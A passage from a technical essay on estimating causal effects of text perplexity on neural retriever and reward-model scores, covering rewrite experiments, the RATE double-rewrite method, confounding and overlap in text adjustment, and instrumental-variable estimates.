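These checks rule out a large loss of relevance but not a small one. Even if the annotators judge all 20 pairs at one temperature to be equal, up to 14% of all such pairs could still be unequal, at the 95% confidence level. The annotators also compared rewrites with originals, whereas the experiment depends on differences between rewrites made at different temperatures. And a lost detail may change a document's embedding without changing an annotator's verdict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small variations in meaning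 are inevitable and matter for estimating a causal effect. They use the temperature experiment as motivation and estimate the effect with an instrument.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6, more than half of its scale, also changed perplexity by less than a tenth of the average gap between human documents and their machine rewrites. The gap fell from 0.44 to 0.43 in DL19, from 0.41 to 0.39 in TREC-COVID and from 0.41 to 0.38 in SCIDOCS. A strong correlation over such a small range of perplexity shows that the averages lie close to a straight line, but it doesn't measure the line's slope.

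### Averages and single documents

Averages can be correlated even if no single document shows the same pattern. In this invented example, a model rewrites two documents at a high and a low temperature.

| | Perplexity, high temperature | Score, high temperature | Perplexity, low temperature | Score, low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 10 | 50 | 4 | 50 |
| Document B | 6 | 50 | 6 | 54 |
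| Average | 8 | 50 | 5 | 52 |

On average, perplexity falls and the score rises. But document A's score did not rise when its perplexity fell. Document B scored higher with no drop in perplexity, perhaps because its low-temperature rewrite kept a name that the other rewrite had lost.

With only six temperatures, any two quantities that change steadily as the temperature rises will correlate strongly. If the rewrites also grew steadily longer, length would correlate with the score about as strongly as perplexity does, and the averages could not show which of the two affected the score.

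Averaging also removes most of the variation between documents, which makes a weak relationship look strong. Suppose the scores of individual documents have a standard deviation of 20 points at every temperature, and the average score falls by one point from each temperature to the next. With 10,000 documents per temperature, each average is accurate to about 0.2 points, so the correlation between temperature and average score is around −0.99. Yet temperature accounts for less than 1% of the variation in individual scores.

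This is how the correlation between averages can be stronger than −0.8 when Huang and colleagues found correlations of only about −0.03 across single documents. Neither figure measures the effect of making one document more predictable, since the correlation across documents also reflects differences in content. Xion and Nejdl compared individual pairs partly because averages hide the variation between them. The temperature rewrites would also support a better analysis, which is to compare the six versions of each document and test whether the more predictable ones score higher when length and details are the same.

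### Edits that a reader can inspect

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty of machine rewriting by assembling documents from known parts. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns this fact into the query "Where was Albert Einstein educated?". They chose facts whose subject and answer are both named in a single sentence of the article, called the evidence sentence. This let them build two documents that both contain the answer but differ in a chosen respect. Each comparison used 250 queries.

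| Feature | Version with more of the feature | Version with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The evidence sentence alone | The evidence sentence and the rest of the article |
| Early position | The evidence sentence at the start | The evidence sentence at the end |
| Literal match | The subject's short name, as in the query | A longer name for the same subject |
| Repetition | The evidence sentence and two others that name the subject | The evidence sentence and two others that do not |

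They measured the preference with a paired t-statistic:

t = average score difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √250)

A t-value beyond ±1.97 is significant at the 5% level. The retrievers gave higher scores to the version with more of the feature in all four comparisons, and repetition had the weakest effect. For literal match, t ranged from 13.3 to 17.2 across six retrievers. Dividing these values by √250, or about 15.8, gives roughly 1, so the average difference was about as large as the standard deviation of the differences. This is a large effect for changing only the name used for the same subject.

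Some of these edits isolate a feature better than others. Moving the evidence sentence keeps all the content, although it may make the text less coherent. Cutting an article to one sentence removes most of its content, so the brevity result combines the effects of length and missing content. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated sentences dilute the evidence when an encoder compresses the whole document into one embedding, which would be a response to content as much as to length. Of the four features, only brevity is strictly a surface statistic, since the other three depend on the query.

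A simple comparison of existing documents can also mislead about the effect of length, because longer documents tend to name the subject more often. When Fayyaz and colleagues grouped documents by length and number of mentions, scores rose with mentions and fell with length. Comparing long and short documents without accounting for mentions would therefore underestimate the penalty for length.

In a final test, the researchers combined several features. One document gave the subject's name twice, followed by a sentence about the subject that did not contain the answer. The other contained the evidence sentence, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. The six dense retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs, and two models that require more computation, ColBERT and ReasonIR-8B, did so in 7.6% and 8.0%. The test shows how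 badly retrievers can fail, but not which feature was responsible, because the documents differ in length, position, repetition and topic at once. Some of the documents with the answer would also be poor results to recommend. In one pair, the document that names the publisher of a video game is mostly about a town in Nigeria.

Huang and colleagues tested whether passage length explains source bias. Machine-written passages are often shorter than human ones, so they lengthened the machine passages, while preserving the meaning, until the human passages were shorter. Retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured the machine passages, although the change in length affected how strongly.

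A convincing test of perplexity would need more than one kind of edit. Researchers could raise the perplexity of the same documents to the same value in several ways, for example by using rarer synonyms in one version and an unusual word order in another. If scores fell equally in both versions, perplexity, or something closely related to it, would be a plausible cause. If they fell only in the version with rare synonyms, the retriever would more likely be responding to word rarity or the loss of words that match the query.

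### RATE: comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Researchers can assemble documents by hand to vary features such as position, but not ones such as tone or helpfulness, which run through a whole text. They can have a language model edit those, but it often changes more than they asked for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when told to change one attribute and nothing else. If typos lower the score, researchers who compare the original with its rewrite will mistake the gain from the corrections for an effect of the attribute.

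Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), deals with this by rewriting twice. They built it for reward models, networks that score a chatbot's replies and so guide its training. It has four steps:

1. Take a reply y to a prompt x, and note whether it has the attribute (W = 1) or lacks it (W = 0).
2. Have a language model rewrite the reply so that it has the opposite value of W.
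3. Have the model rewrite the result again, back to the original value of W.
4. Subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, using only the two rewrites.

In symbols, R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y with the attribute value w. The difference for each reply is

for W = 1: δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

for W = 0: δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

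The average of δ over all replies estimates the attribute's average effect. The calculation does not use the original's score. It compares two texts that have both been through the rewriter, so corrected typos should benefit them equally.

In an invented example, a ranker starts every document at 50 points, adds 2 for plain wording and subtracts 3 for typos. The true effect of plain wording is 2 points. The rewriter changes the wording as asked but also corrects all typos.

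| Original | Original's score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate, with typos | 47 | 52 (plain) | 50 (ornate) | 52 − 47 = 5 | 52 − 50 = 2 |
| Plain, with typos | 49 | 50 (ornate) | 52 (plain) | 49 − 50 = −1 | 52 − 50 = 2 |

The single rewrite gives 5 for one document and −1 for the other, which has the wrong sign. These errors cancel if ornate and plain documents are equally common and have equally many typos. If only the ornate documents have typos, a plain original scores 52 and its ornate rewrite scores 50. The single-rewrite estimates are then 5 and 2, which average 3.5, while the double rewrite still gives 2.

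### When double rewriting gives the right answer

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is valid under two assumptions. They divide the features of a text into the target attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes, and features ξ that it may change by accident. One assumption is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so ξ has the same distribution after a rewrite towards W = 1 as after a rewrite towards W = 0. The other is that the reward is a sum of two parts:

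R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

The average difference between the two rewrites is then

[ R₁(x, 1, Z) + E R₂(x, ξ) ] − [ R₁(x, 0, Z) + E R₂(x, ξ) ] = R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z)

The accidental part has the same average on both sides, so it cancels and leaves only the effect of changing W. The researchers describe these conditions as sufficient. The proof shows that imperfect rewrites can yield a correct estimate, but not that they always do.

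The invented ranker shows how each assumption can fail. Suppose the rewriter also shortens a text, but only when making it plain, and the ranker adds a point for brevity. The accidental change then depends on the direction of the rewrite, and the double rewrite gives 3 instead of 2. Or suppose typos lower the score by 3 points in plain text but only 1 in ornate text, so the score is no longer the sum of separate parts for wording and typos. Plain wording then adds 2 points in a clean text and nothing in a text with typos, but the double rewrite gives 2 for every document because it compares only clean texts.

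Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case with an obvious right answer. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that started with a vowel. A reward model should penalize the typos but not the vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, had a reward of −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both had −5.6. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is −2 points, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference in average reward between the groups both moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

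In another test, the "reward model" was a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, so length should have little effect. The researchers selected reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positivity, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. The estimate from the plain comparison closely followed this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but became steadily more negative, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness, which should raise rewards, as the researchers increased its correlation with complexity in the data. Both rewriting methods gave fairly stable estimates, especially the double rewrite.

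On leading reward models, whose true effects are unknown, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' reported preference for long replies may be mainly an artifact of plain comparisons. That conclusion depends on the two assumptions holding for length. The tests with known answers support these assumptions but cannot guarantee that they hold for other models and data.

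### What the method would need for perplexity in rankers

A ranker, like a reward model, takes two texts and returns a number, so the same arithmetic works with the query in place of the prompt and the document in place of the reply. The rewriting is harder because a language model can follow an instruction to make a review more positive but can't directly target a given perplexity. Researchers would have to define the attribute as perplexity above or below a threshold under a named model, ask for more or less predictable wording, measure the rewrites and discard those that missed. Discarding rewrites can introduce its own bias, for instance if the most predictable ones left out a technical detail.

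Machine rewriting also tends to lower perplexity by itself, so the accidental change would affect the same statistic as the intended one. A human document with high perplexity might not return to its original level after two rewrites, and the estimate would then apply to a smaller difference in perplexity than the one between human and machine text. One advantage is that both texts in the comparison would be machine-written, so features common to all machine text would not affect the result.

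The assumption about direction is the most doubtful one. A rewriter that makes a text less predictable will often replace common words with rare ones, and some of those common words will be ones that people type into a search engine. Lowering perplexity would not cause the same loss. Since retrievers respond strongly to literal matches, as Fayyaz and colleagues found, researchers using the double rewrite could mistake the effect of missing query words for an effect of perplexity. The rewriter would at least have to keep names, numbers and query words unchanged in both directions. It could not identify the query words without seeing the query, so researchers would have to lock those words in the text and let it change only the rest.

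The effects of perplexity, typos and length may also not be additive. The encoder in a dense retriever can combine these features in any way before it produces the embedding, so the terms summed in the dot product are not separate contributions from each feature. Researchers could test for interactions by repeating the estimate on texts with and without an added feature, such as typos, while preventing the rewriter from changing that feature.

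One easy check, taken from the original method, is to compare the scores of the originals with those of the rewrites of their rewrites. The two distributions should match if rewriting changed only the target attribute. When Reber and colleagues made this comparison for the sentiment of chatbot replies, the distribution shifted clearly, which revealed accidental changes that reading a few examples might miss. A match would not prove that the rewrites were faithful, because a lost detail and a corrected typo can have opposite effects on the score. Someone would still have to check that all three versions answer the query equally well. Some texts are also unsuitable for a given edit. When GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative, it produced phrases such as "frustratingly square". A list of part numbers would be about as hard to phrase more predictably.

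A simpler variant, used in research on language models as judges, is to have one model rewrite both texts in the same style. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why such judges favour their own answers over those of other models. They measured this self-preference as the share of comparisons a model's answers won when it was the judge, minus the share they won when a panel of strong models judged. For Llama-3.1-8B, paired with the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 18.7 percentage points. It fell to 7.2 points after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sets of answers in the same attractive style. Style therefore seems to account for much of the preference, although the rewriting may also have evened out other differences between the answers. In a retrieval experiment, one model could rewrite both a human document and its machine rewrite in the same style. If their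 perplexities became similar and the retriever still favoured the text derived from the machine version, something other than perplexity would have to explain the remaining preference.

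## Confounder: separating style from meaning in the same text

Researchers who score existing documents instead of rewriting them have to account for topic, because predictable documents tend to cover different topics from unpredictable ones. If topic also affects the relevance score, a simple comparison mixes its effect with that of predictability, and the estimated effect of predictability can have the wrong sign.

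### How topic can reverse a comparison

Suppose a collection holds 100 chat pages and 100 research papers, and a retriever scores them all for the same technical query.

| | Low-perplexity documents | Average score | High-perplexity documents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat pages | 80 | 0.62 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Research papers | 20 | 0.82 | 80 | 0.80 |
| All documents | 100 | 0.66 | 100 | 0.76 |

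Low-perplexity documents score 0.10 lower than high-perplexity ones overall, but 0.02 higher within each topic. The overall difference has the wrong sign because most low-perplexity documents are chat pages, which score poorly for this query at any perplexity.

The back-door adjustment formula removes the effect of topic:

E[ score | do(perplexity = p) ] = Σ E[ score | perplexity = p, topic = t ] × P(topic = t)

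The sum runs over the topics t, with each topic weighted by its share of the whole collection, here one half. For low perplexity this gives 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.72, and for high perplexity 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.70. The adjusted difference is +0.02. The plain averages instead weight each topic by its share of the documents at each perplexity level, so chat pages get 0.8 in one average and 0.2 in the other.

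The adjusted figure is correct only if topic is the sole confounder. If the predictable papers are mostly review articles that cover the query more fully, part of the 0.02 comes from their content. Topic is a crude proxy for document semantics, and a better one has to capture much more of each document's content.

### The exact roles of semantics and true relevance

The graph of Wang and colleagues contains one back-door path from perplexity to the score:

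perplexity ← document semantics → true relevance → score

Of the three variables labeled confounders, only document semantics is a common cause of perplexity and the score. Holding it fixed blocks the confounding path between them, but holding query semantics fixed does not.

True relevance lies on the path, but holding it fixed is not enough once the graph has the more accurate arrows from both kinds of semantics straight to the score. The content of a document can then still affect its score directly. A second path also appears:

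perplexity ← document semantics → true relevance ← query semantics → score

True relevance is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path.

### Using relevant pairs only

Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of perplexity only from queries paired with relevant documents, because source bias concerns the order of relevant documents from different sources. But selecting only relevant pairs keeps true relevance fixed.

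In an invented example, half of the queries are technical and half are casual. A retriever gives every document 0.8 for a technical query and 0.6 for a casual one, so neither perplexity nor content has any effect. If it scores every document in the collection above for every query, low-perplexity and high-perplexity documents both average 0.70. Now suppose that papers are relevant only to technical queries and chat pages only to casual ones. Among the relevant pairs, the low-perplexity documents (80 chat pages and 20 papers) average 0.64, and the high-perplexity ones average 0.76. Keeping only the relevant pairs therefore creates a difference of −0.12.

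Comparing documents for the same query removes this false difference. This comparison also matches how a search engine works, since it ranks documents for one query at a time. The data from Wang and colleagues partly avoids the problem because it pairs each relevant human document with its machine rewrite, which balances content and queries between the two sources. That pairing doesn't balance them across levels of perplexity, so directly regressing score on perplexity could still give a misleading estimate.

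The estimate also covers only relevant pairs, while most documents that a retriever scores for any query are irrelevant. The most harmful mistake is to rank a fluent irrelevant page above a poorly written relevant one. Perplexity might matter more or less when the content is a poor match, and an estimate from relevant pairs does not measure that difference.

If smooth wording makes an assessor more likely to mark a document relevant, the rougher documents among those marked tend to have better content, as they do in a search engine's top ten. Selecting only marked documents could therefore hide a ranking model's real preference for low perplexity.

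### Why adjusting for the full text fails

Adjusting for topic is too crude, but adjusting for the entire text doesn't work either, even though the text contains the document's meaning. The adjustment formula requires the average scores of low-perplexity and high-perplexity documents with the same text. Because a text has only one perplexity under a given language model, one of those two groups is always empty.

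The formula requires overlap, meaning that every kind of content occurs both with and without the treatment:

0 < P( low perplexity | adjustment variables ) < 1

This probability is the propensity score. In the example, it is 0.8 for chat pages and 0.2 for papers. If we adjust for the full text, the score is always 0 or 1.

Estimates become unreliable even before overlap fails completely. Inverse propensity weighting, a common method, divides each document's weight by the probability of the treatment it actually has. If 20 of 100 papers have low perplexity, each of those 20 counts five times, so together they represent all 100. If only one paper had low perplexity, it would count 100 times, and the estimate would depend heavily on a single score.

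*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) describes the same problem for politeness in emails. A researcher has to adjust for enough of the text to remove confounding, but not so much that the adjustment variables reveal the treatment. Replacing the text with an embedding may not help, because a good embedding also encodes the wording.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from a representation of the text. Then, for any α between 0 and 0.5,

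share of documents with a propensity score between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

If a document's propensity score is between α and 1 − α, even the best guess about its treatment is wrong with a probability of at least α. If a share s of the documents is in that range, the overall error rate is at least s × α. So if a classifier predicts the treatment with 2% errors, at most 20% of documents can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The lowest achievable error rate, R, is unknown, but any classifier's error rate on new documents is an upper estimate of it. Researchers could apply this check directly to perplexity by training a classifier to tell from a document's embedding whether its perplexity is above or below the median.

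Too much text can reduce overlap even when the treatment is not part of the text. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden variable, with good overlap. They then estimated propensity scores from many sparse features related to that variable, as words in a document might be. As they added features, more of the estimates fell below 0.03 or above 0.97.

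Texts generated for an experiment can also have this problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer a language model to vary a chosen feature, the treatment. They report that naive estimates of its effect are still significantly biased, because the text mixes information about the treatment with information about other variables. They reduce the bias by residualizing those variables. Residualizing a variable means keeping only the part of it that other variables do not predict.

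### Compressing a text to two numbers

Gui and Veitch divide a text into wording that depends only on the treatment, such as politeness, wording that depends only on other properties, such as the subject, and wording that depends on both. The first kind destroys overlap and is not needed for adjustment. They define the effect of politeness as the average change in outcome, across polite texts, from switching politeness on or off while the rest of the wording stays the same. They call this a controlled direct effect.

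Nobody can mark out these parts in a real text. Gui and Veitch show that, under their assumptions, it is enough to adjust for two predictions:

Q₀ = expected outcome for this text without the treatment

Q₁ = expected outcome for this text with the treatment

If two texts have the same Q₀ and the same Q₁, any other difference between them cannot confound the comparison, since it does not change the outcome. A word that only signals politeness should leave both numbers alone, so a polite text and a rude one can share the same pair. The procedure has three steps:

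1. Train a small version of BERT, called DistilBERT, to predict Q₀ and Q₁. It also learns to predict the treatment, which discourages it from discarding confounding information.
2. Estimate each text's propensity score, g, from Q₀ and Q₁ alone.
3. Combine the results, with A = 1 for treated texts and 0 for others, Y for the outcome, and p for the share of treated texts:

effect = average of [ (A / p) × (Y − Q₀) − ((1 − A) / p) × (g / (1 − g)) × (Y − Q₀) ]

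The first term compares the outcomes of treated texts with the outcomes predicted for the same texts without treatment. The second term uses untreated texts to correct errors in those predictions, giving most weight to those that resemble treated texts.

Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a five-star review, as opposed to one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome so that the true effect was either 0 or 1. Across eight settings, the average error of their method was between 0.002 and 0.114. Using the outcome predictions alone gave errors between 0.076 and 0.563, although the predictions were more accurate in one setting. The 95% confidence intervals of their method were still too narrow, containing the true effect in 57% to 87% of repetitions, but those from the predictions alone contained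 it in only 0% to 2%.

They also applied it to consumer complaints about financial companies. An unadjusted comparison suggested that politeness lowered the chance of a reply within 15 days by 3.8 percentage points. After adjustment, politeness raised it by 20 points.

Neubrander and colleagues tested the method on about 13,500 Amazon reviews of health products, with positive or negative wording as the treatment, and found almost no overlap. In the median run, only 2% to 6% of documents had propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and at least 85% of scores were exactly 0 or 1. The treatment could be inferred from the two predictions themselves. The failure may be partly because Neubrander and colleagues estimated propensity scores with a random forest, which returns exact zeros and ones more readily than the smoother method Gui and Veitch used.

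This approach needs no list of treatment words, so researchers could try it on perplexity. But it assumes that wording which merely reveals the treatment has no further effect on the outcome. That is plausible when a reader notices that an email is polite, but implausible for a ranker, because its score can depend on every word.

A ranker also returns the same score whenever it gets the same query and text, so for a low-perplexity document, the score predicted at low perplexity should equal the actual score. The score predicted at high perplexity has to be extrapolated from other documents, and that extrapolation determines the estimate.

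### How much a summary leaves out

Since any usable summary of a text is incomplete, it helps to know how much error the omissions could cause. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, provide a bound. They divide a text into the attribute of interest, a, and all its other language, c, and define the isolated effect as

isolated effect = E[ Y(a = 1, c) − Y(a = 0, c) ]

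where c has the same distribution in both terms. They contrast this with the natural effect, which includes whatever usually accompanies the attribute. In the example of chat pages and papers, −0.10 corresponds to the natural effect and +0.02 to the isolated one, if topic is all that matters.

Their estimator combines a model of the outcome with inverse propensity weights, and it is unbiased if either the model or the weights are correct. Both rely on a summary of c. Two quantities measure the quality of that summary, and lower is better for both:

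fidelity: σ² = average of (outcome − predicted outcome)²

overlap: ν² = average of (propensity weight)²

The bias from omitted language then satisfies

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

C_Y measures how much the omitted language would add to the prediction of the outcome, and C_D measures how much it would add to the weights. Researchers cannot estimate either from the data, so they have to assume values. The robustness value, |estimated effect| / (σν), is the smallest C_Y × C_D at which the bias could cancel the effect.

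For the 200 documents in the example, with topic as the summary, 160 have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 40 have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. This gives ν² = 6.25 and ν = 2.5. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05, σν is 0.125 and the robustness value is 0.02/0.125 = 0.16, so omitted content could cancel the effect if C_Y and C_D were both 0.4.

If a much more detailed summary halves σ to 0.025, but 99% of the documents with any given summary have the same level of perplexity, then ν rises to about 10 and σν to about 0.25. Because of this trade-off between fidelity and overlap, the possible bias doubles for the same C_Y and C_D, even though the summary predicts scores better.

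Lin and colleagues tested the estimator on Amazon reviews, simulating "helpful" vote counts that depended on ten categories of words. They treated each category in turn as the attribute of interest and adjusted for two to nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, overlap got worse but fidelity improved by more, and the estimates approached the true effects.

A harder test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and a clinical trial provided the true difference between the drugs. Lin and colleagues tried summaries ranging from word categories to large embeddings. Every 95% interval contained both the trial's result and zero, so the test could not establish that any summary was adequate. One embedding, MPNet, had far worse overlap than the other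 summaries. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved its overlap, left its fidelity about the same, and moved its estimate inside the trial's confidence interval.

A ranker is an unfavourable case for the bound. People's reactions to a text vary partly because of noise, which no summary of the text could predict. A ranker's scores have no such noise, so once the query is fixed, the omitted language accounts for everything the summary fails to predict, and C_Y is at its maximum of 1. In the example, a C_D of 0.16 would then be enough to cancel the effect.

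### Dropping words and masking words

Another approach is to remove words from the text before summarizing it. Zhang and Cai try to keep only the words that carry confounding information. In their application the treatment is intravenous fluid for hospital patients with sepsis, and the text is a physician's note. A network called a selector gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, and other networks predict the treatment and the outcome from the selected tokens. Training minimizes

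prediction error + μ × sparsity penalty + γ × dependence( treatment residual, outcome residual )

A residual is an actual value minus its prediction, and μ and γ set the strength of the penalties. If the selected words contain every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, the treatment and outcome residuals should be unrelated. Dependence between them shows that the selection is insufficient, provided that the noise in the treatment is independent of the noise in the outcome. A lack of dependence does not prove that the selection is sufficient.

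Zhang and Cai simulated treatments and outcomes from real notes 200 times. They compared their method with DragonNet and CausalBERT, which use the whole note.

| Method | Propensity scores outside 0.03–0.97 | Average error, inverse weighting | Average error, weighting plus outcome model | 95% intervals containing the truth, weighting plus outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DragonNet | 28.9% | 1.19 | 0.32 | 85% |
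| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 1.39 | 0.35 | 87.5% |
| Word selection | 10.7% | 0.70 | 0.26 | 90% |
| Word selection without the dependence penalty | 17.4% | 0.98 | 0.28 | 90% |

The selected words included all five that the researchers had used to create the confounding, including "sepsis" and "pneumonia". Selection clearly improved overlap but did not give the smallest errors. Estimates from an outcome model alone had average errors of 0.14 to 0.19 across all the methods, although their intervals contained the true value at most 21% of the time.

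Neubrander and colleagues remove the words that define the treatment. If the treatment is sentiment, deleting "loved" and "hated" from "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" leaves sentences that differ only in "book" and "movie", which are the confounding information. They prove that deleting such words preserves overlap if the remaining text is related to the treatment only through the true confounders. In 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5, they represented each document by its mix of topics. With the full text, an average of 99.98% of documents had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, and inverse weighting had a bias of 0.090. Deleting the treatment words reduced these figures to 1.7% and 0.009.

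Erasing all information about the treatment from the summary doesn't work as well. True confounders help predict the treatment, so this erases them too. When Neubrander and colleagues tried it with a method called LEACE, the bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment.

For language models, which need word order and context, they replace treatment words with a blank symbol during training. They estimate effects on the original text, because the pattern of blanks could itself reveal the treatment. They also add a penalty whenever the network predicts a propensity score g outside a chosen range:

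penalty = (α − g)² if g < α, (g − (1 − α))² if g > 1 − α, and 0 otherwise

On health product reviews, they simulated yes-or-no and numerical outcomes, each with weak and strong confounding. The mean squared errors are listed below, using the best of the three versions of Gui and Veitch's method in each setting.

| Method | Yes/no, weak | Yes/no, strong | Numerical, weak | Numerical, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
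| No adjustment | 0.023 | 0.055 | 0.367 | 1.124 |
| Gui and Veitch | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Masking and penalty | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| Penalty without masking | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.065 |

Masking combined with the penalty did best for both yes-or-no outcomes. The penalty alone beat Gui and Veitch's method in three settings and did worse in the fourth.

### Perplexity has no word list

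Masking works for sentiment because a dictionary can list the positive and negative words. No such list exists for perplexity, because a word's predictability depends on its context. "York" is very likely after "New" and unlikely after "the". Deleting a word also changes the probabilities of its neighbours.

A researcher could instead mask the least predictable words in each document. In "The patient received dexamethasone for croup", these would probably be "dexamethasone" and "croup". But those two words carry most of the meaning, which is the confounder. Without them, the sentence could come from thousands of documents, and the number of blanks would still indicate how unpredictable the original was.

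Word selection has a related problem. Its check on residuals assumes independent noise, but perplexity has none given the full text because it is a function of the document's own words. Fluid therapy is different because it happens to a patient, and a note can leave it partly undetermined. The check could still be a useful warning. If unexplained differences in perplexity and score go together, the selected words may have missed something that affects both. Adding more words might remove this dependence but would also bring back the overlap problem.

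The penalty without masking transfers more easily because it needs no word list, but a network can satisfy it by making less confident predictions even if its representation still reveals the treatment. Researchers would therefore have to train a separate classifier on the representation and apply the overlap bound to its error rate. As with double rewriting, they would also have to choose a threshold between high and low perplexity, and the estimate would depend on that threshold.

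A more promising option is to summarize a document's content without its wording. In the weight-loss study, Lin and colleagues included a summary consisting of seven attributes that GPT-3.5 extracted from each post, and it had one of the two highest robustness values. For a ranker, the summary might list a document's subject, the people and things it names, and the facts it states. A human-written document and a faithful machine rewrite would have nearly the same summary, so the same content would occur at different levels of perplexity.

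But such a list can only account for confounding by meaning. Word rarity and the number of words shared with the query can also affect both perplexity and the score, and a summary of meaning deliberately omits them. Adjusting for these as well is reasonable, but each added wording feature brings the summary closer to the full text, where overlap fails. How many to include depends on what "the effect of perplexity" means. For example, if the summary includes word rarity, the estimate excludes any effect that perplexity has because rare words raise it.

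Unlike researchers who study emails or patients, those who study a ranker can submit any text and observe its score. When documents of one kind are missing, they can have a language model create them by rewriting other documents, as *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) proposes for text in general. If they must use existing documents and cannot measure every confounder, they need an instrument, and Wang and colleagues use the document's source as one.

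## Instrument: estimating the effect from who wrote the document

Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of perplexity with two-stage least squares. This regression method uses only the variation in perplexity that comes from the instrument, which is whether a human or a machine wrote the document.

### Two regressions

A linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Two-stage least squares fits two such lines. With S = 1 for a machine rewrite and S = 0 for a human original, Wang and colleagues fit

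first stage: perplexity = β₁ × S + remainder

second stage: score = β₂ × (perplexity predicted by the first stage) + remainder

The first stage predicts perplexity from the source alone, so all human documents get one value and all machine rewrites get another. Anything else that affects perplexity, including a document's subject, goes into the remainder. The second stage relates the score to the predicted perplexity instead of the actual one. Its coefficient, β₂, estimates how much the score changes per unit of perplexity, and content cannot influence this estimate if the human documents and machine rewrites have the same content.

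The printed equations have no intercept (constant term), but Wang and colleagues must have used one. Without it, the first stage would predict zero perplexity for every human document, and β₁ would be the average perplexity of the rewrites, which is positive. Their β₁ is between −0.38 and −0.44, so it must be the rewrites' average perplexity minus the human documents' average. *IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can find valid instruments, gives the usual version of the equations, with an intercept in both stages.

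### Eighteen coefficients

Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ for six retrievers, all trained on MS MARCO, using only the relevant documents in the three collections from their temperature experiment. In the table below, "BERT" and "RoBERTa" are dense retrievers built on those language models. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05, which means that a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if the true value were zero.

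| Collection | BERT | RoBERTa | ANCE | TAS-B | Contriever | coCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 | −9.32* | −28.15* | −0.52* | −0.96* | −0.02 | −0.69* |
| TREC-COVID | −1.69* | +2.42 | +0.09 | −0.48* | −0.05* | −0.32* |
| SCIDOCS | −2.44 | −6.42* | −0.23 | −0.39 | −0.02 | −0.26 |

Ten of the 18 coefficients are significant, and all ten are negative, as the perplexity hypothesis predicts. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 tests. The evidence is uneven across datasets, with five significant coefficients on DL19 and only one on SCIDOCS. Four remain significant if we divide the threshold by 18 to allow for the number of tests: BERT and RoBERTa on DL19, Contriever on TREC-COVID, and RoBERTa on SCIDOCS. The two positive coefficients, for RoBERTa and ANCE on TREC-COVID, have p-values of 0.08 and 0.21.

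The sizes of the coefficients are not comparable between retrievers, because each retriever has its own scale of scores. RoBERTa's coefficient on DL19 is 54 times ANCE's, but multiplying all of ANCE's document embeddings by 54 would multiply its scores and its coefficient by 54 without changing its rankings. A fairer comparison would divide each coefficient by the spread of that retriever's scores.

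Wang and colleagues describe the effect as relatively weak but argue that it still matters because retrieval depends on the order of scores, so even a slight advantage can consistently put machine-written documents ahead. That is plausible for a document and its own rewrite, whose scores are usually close, but less so for documents with different content, whose scores may be much further apart.

### The ratio behind the coefficient

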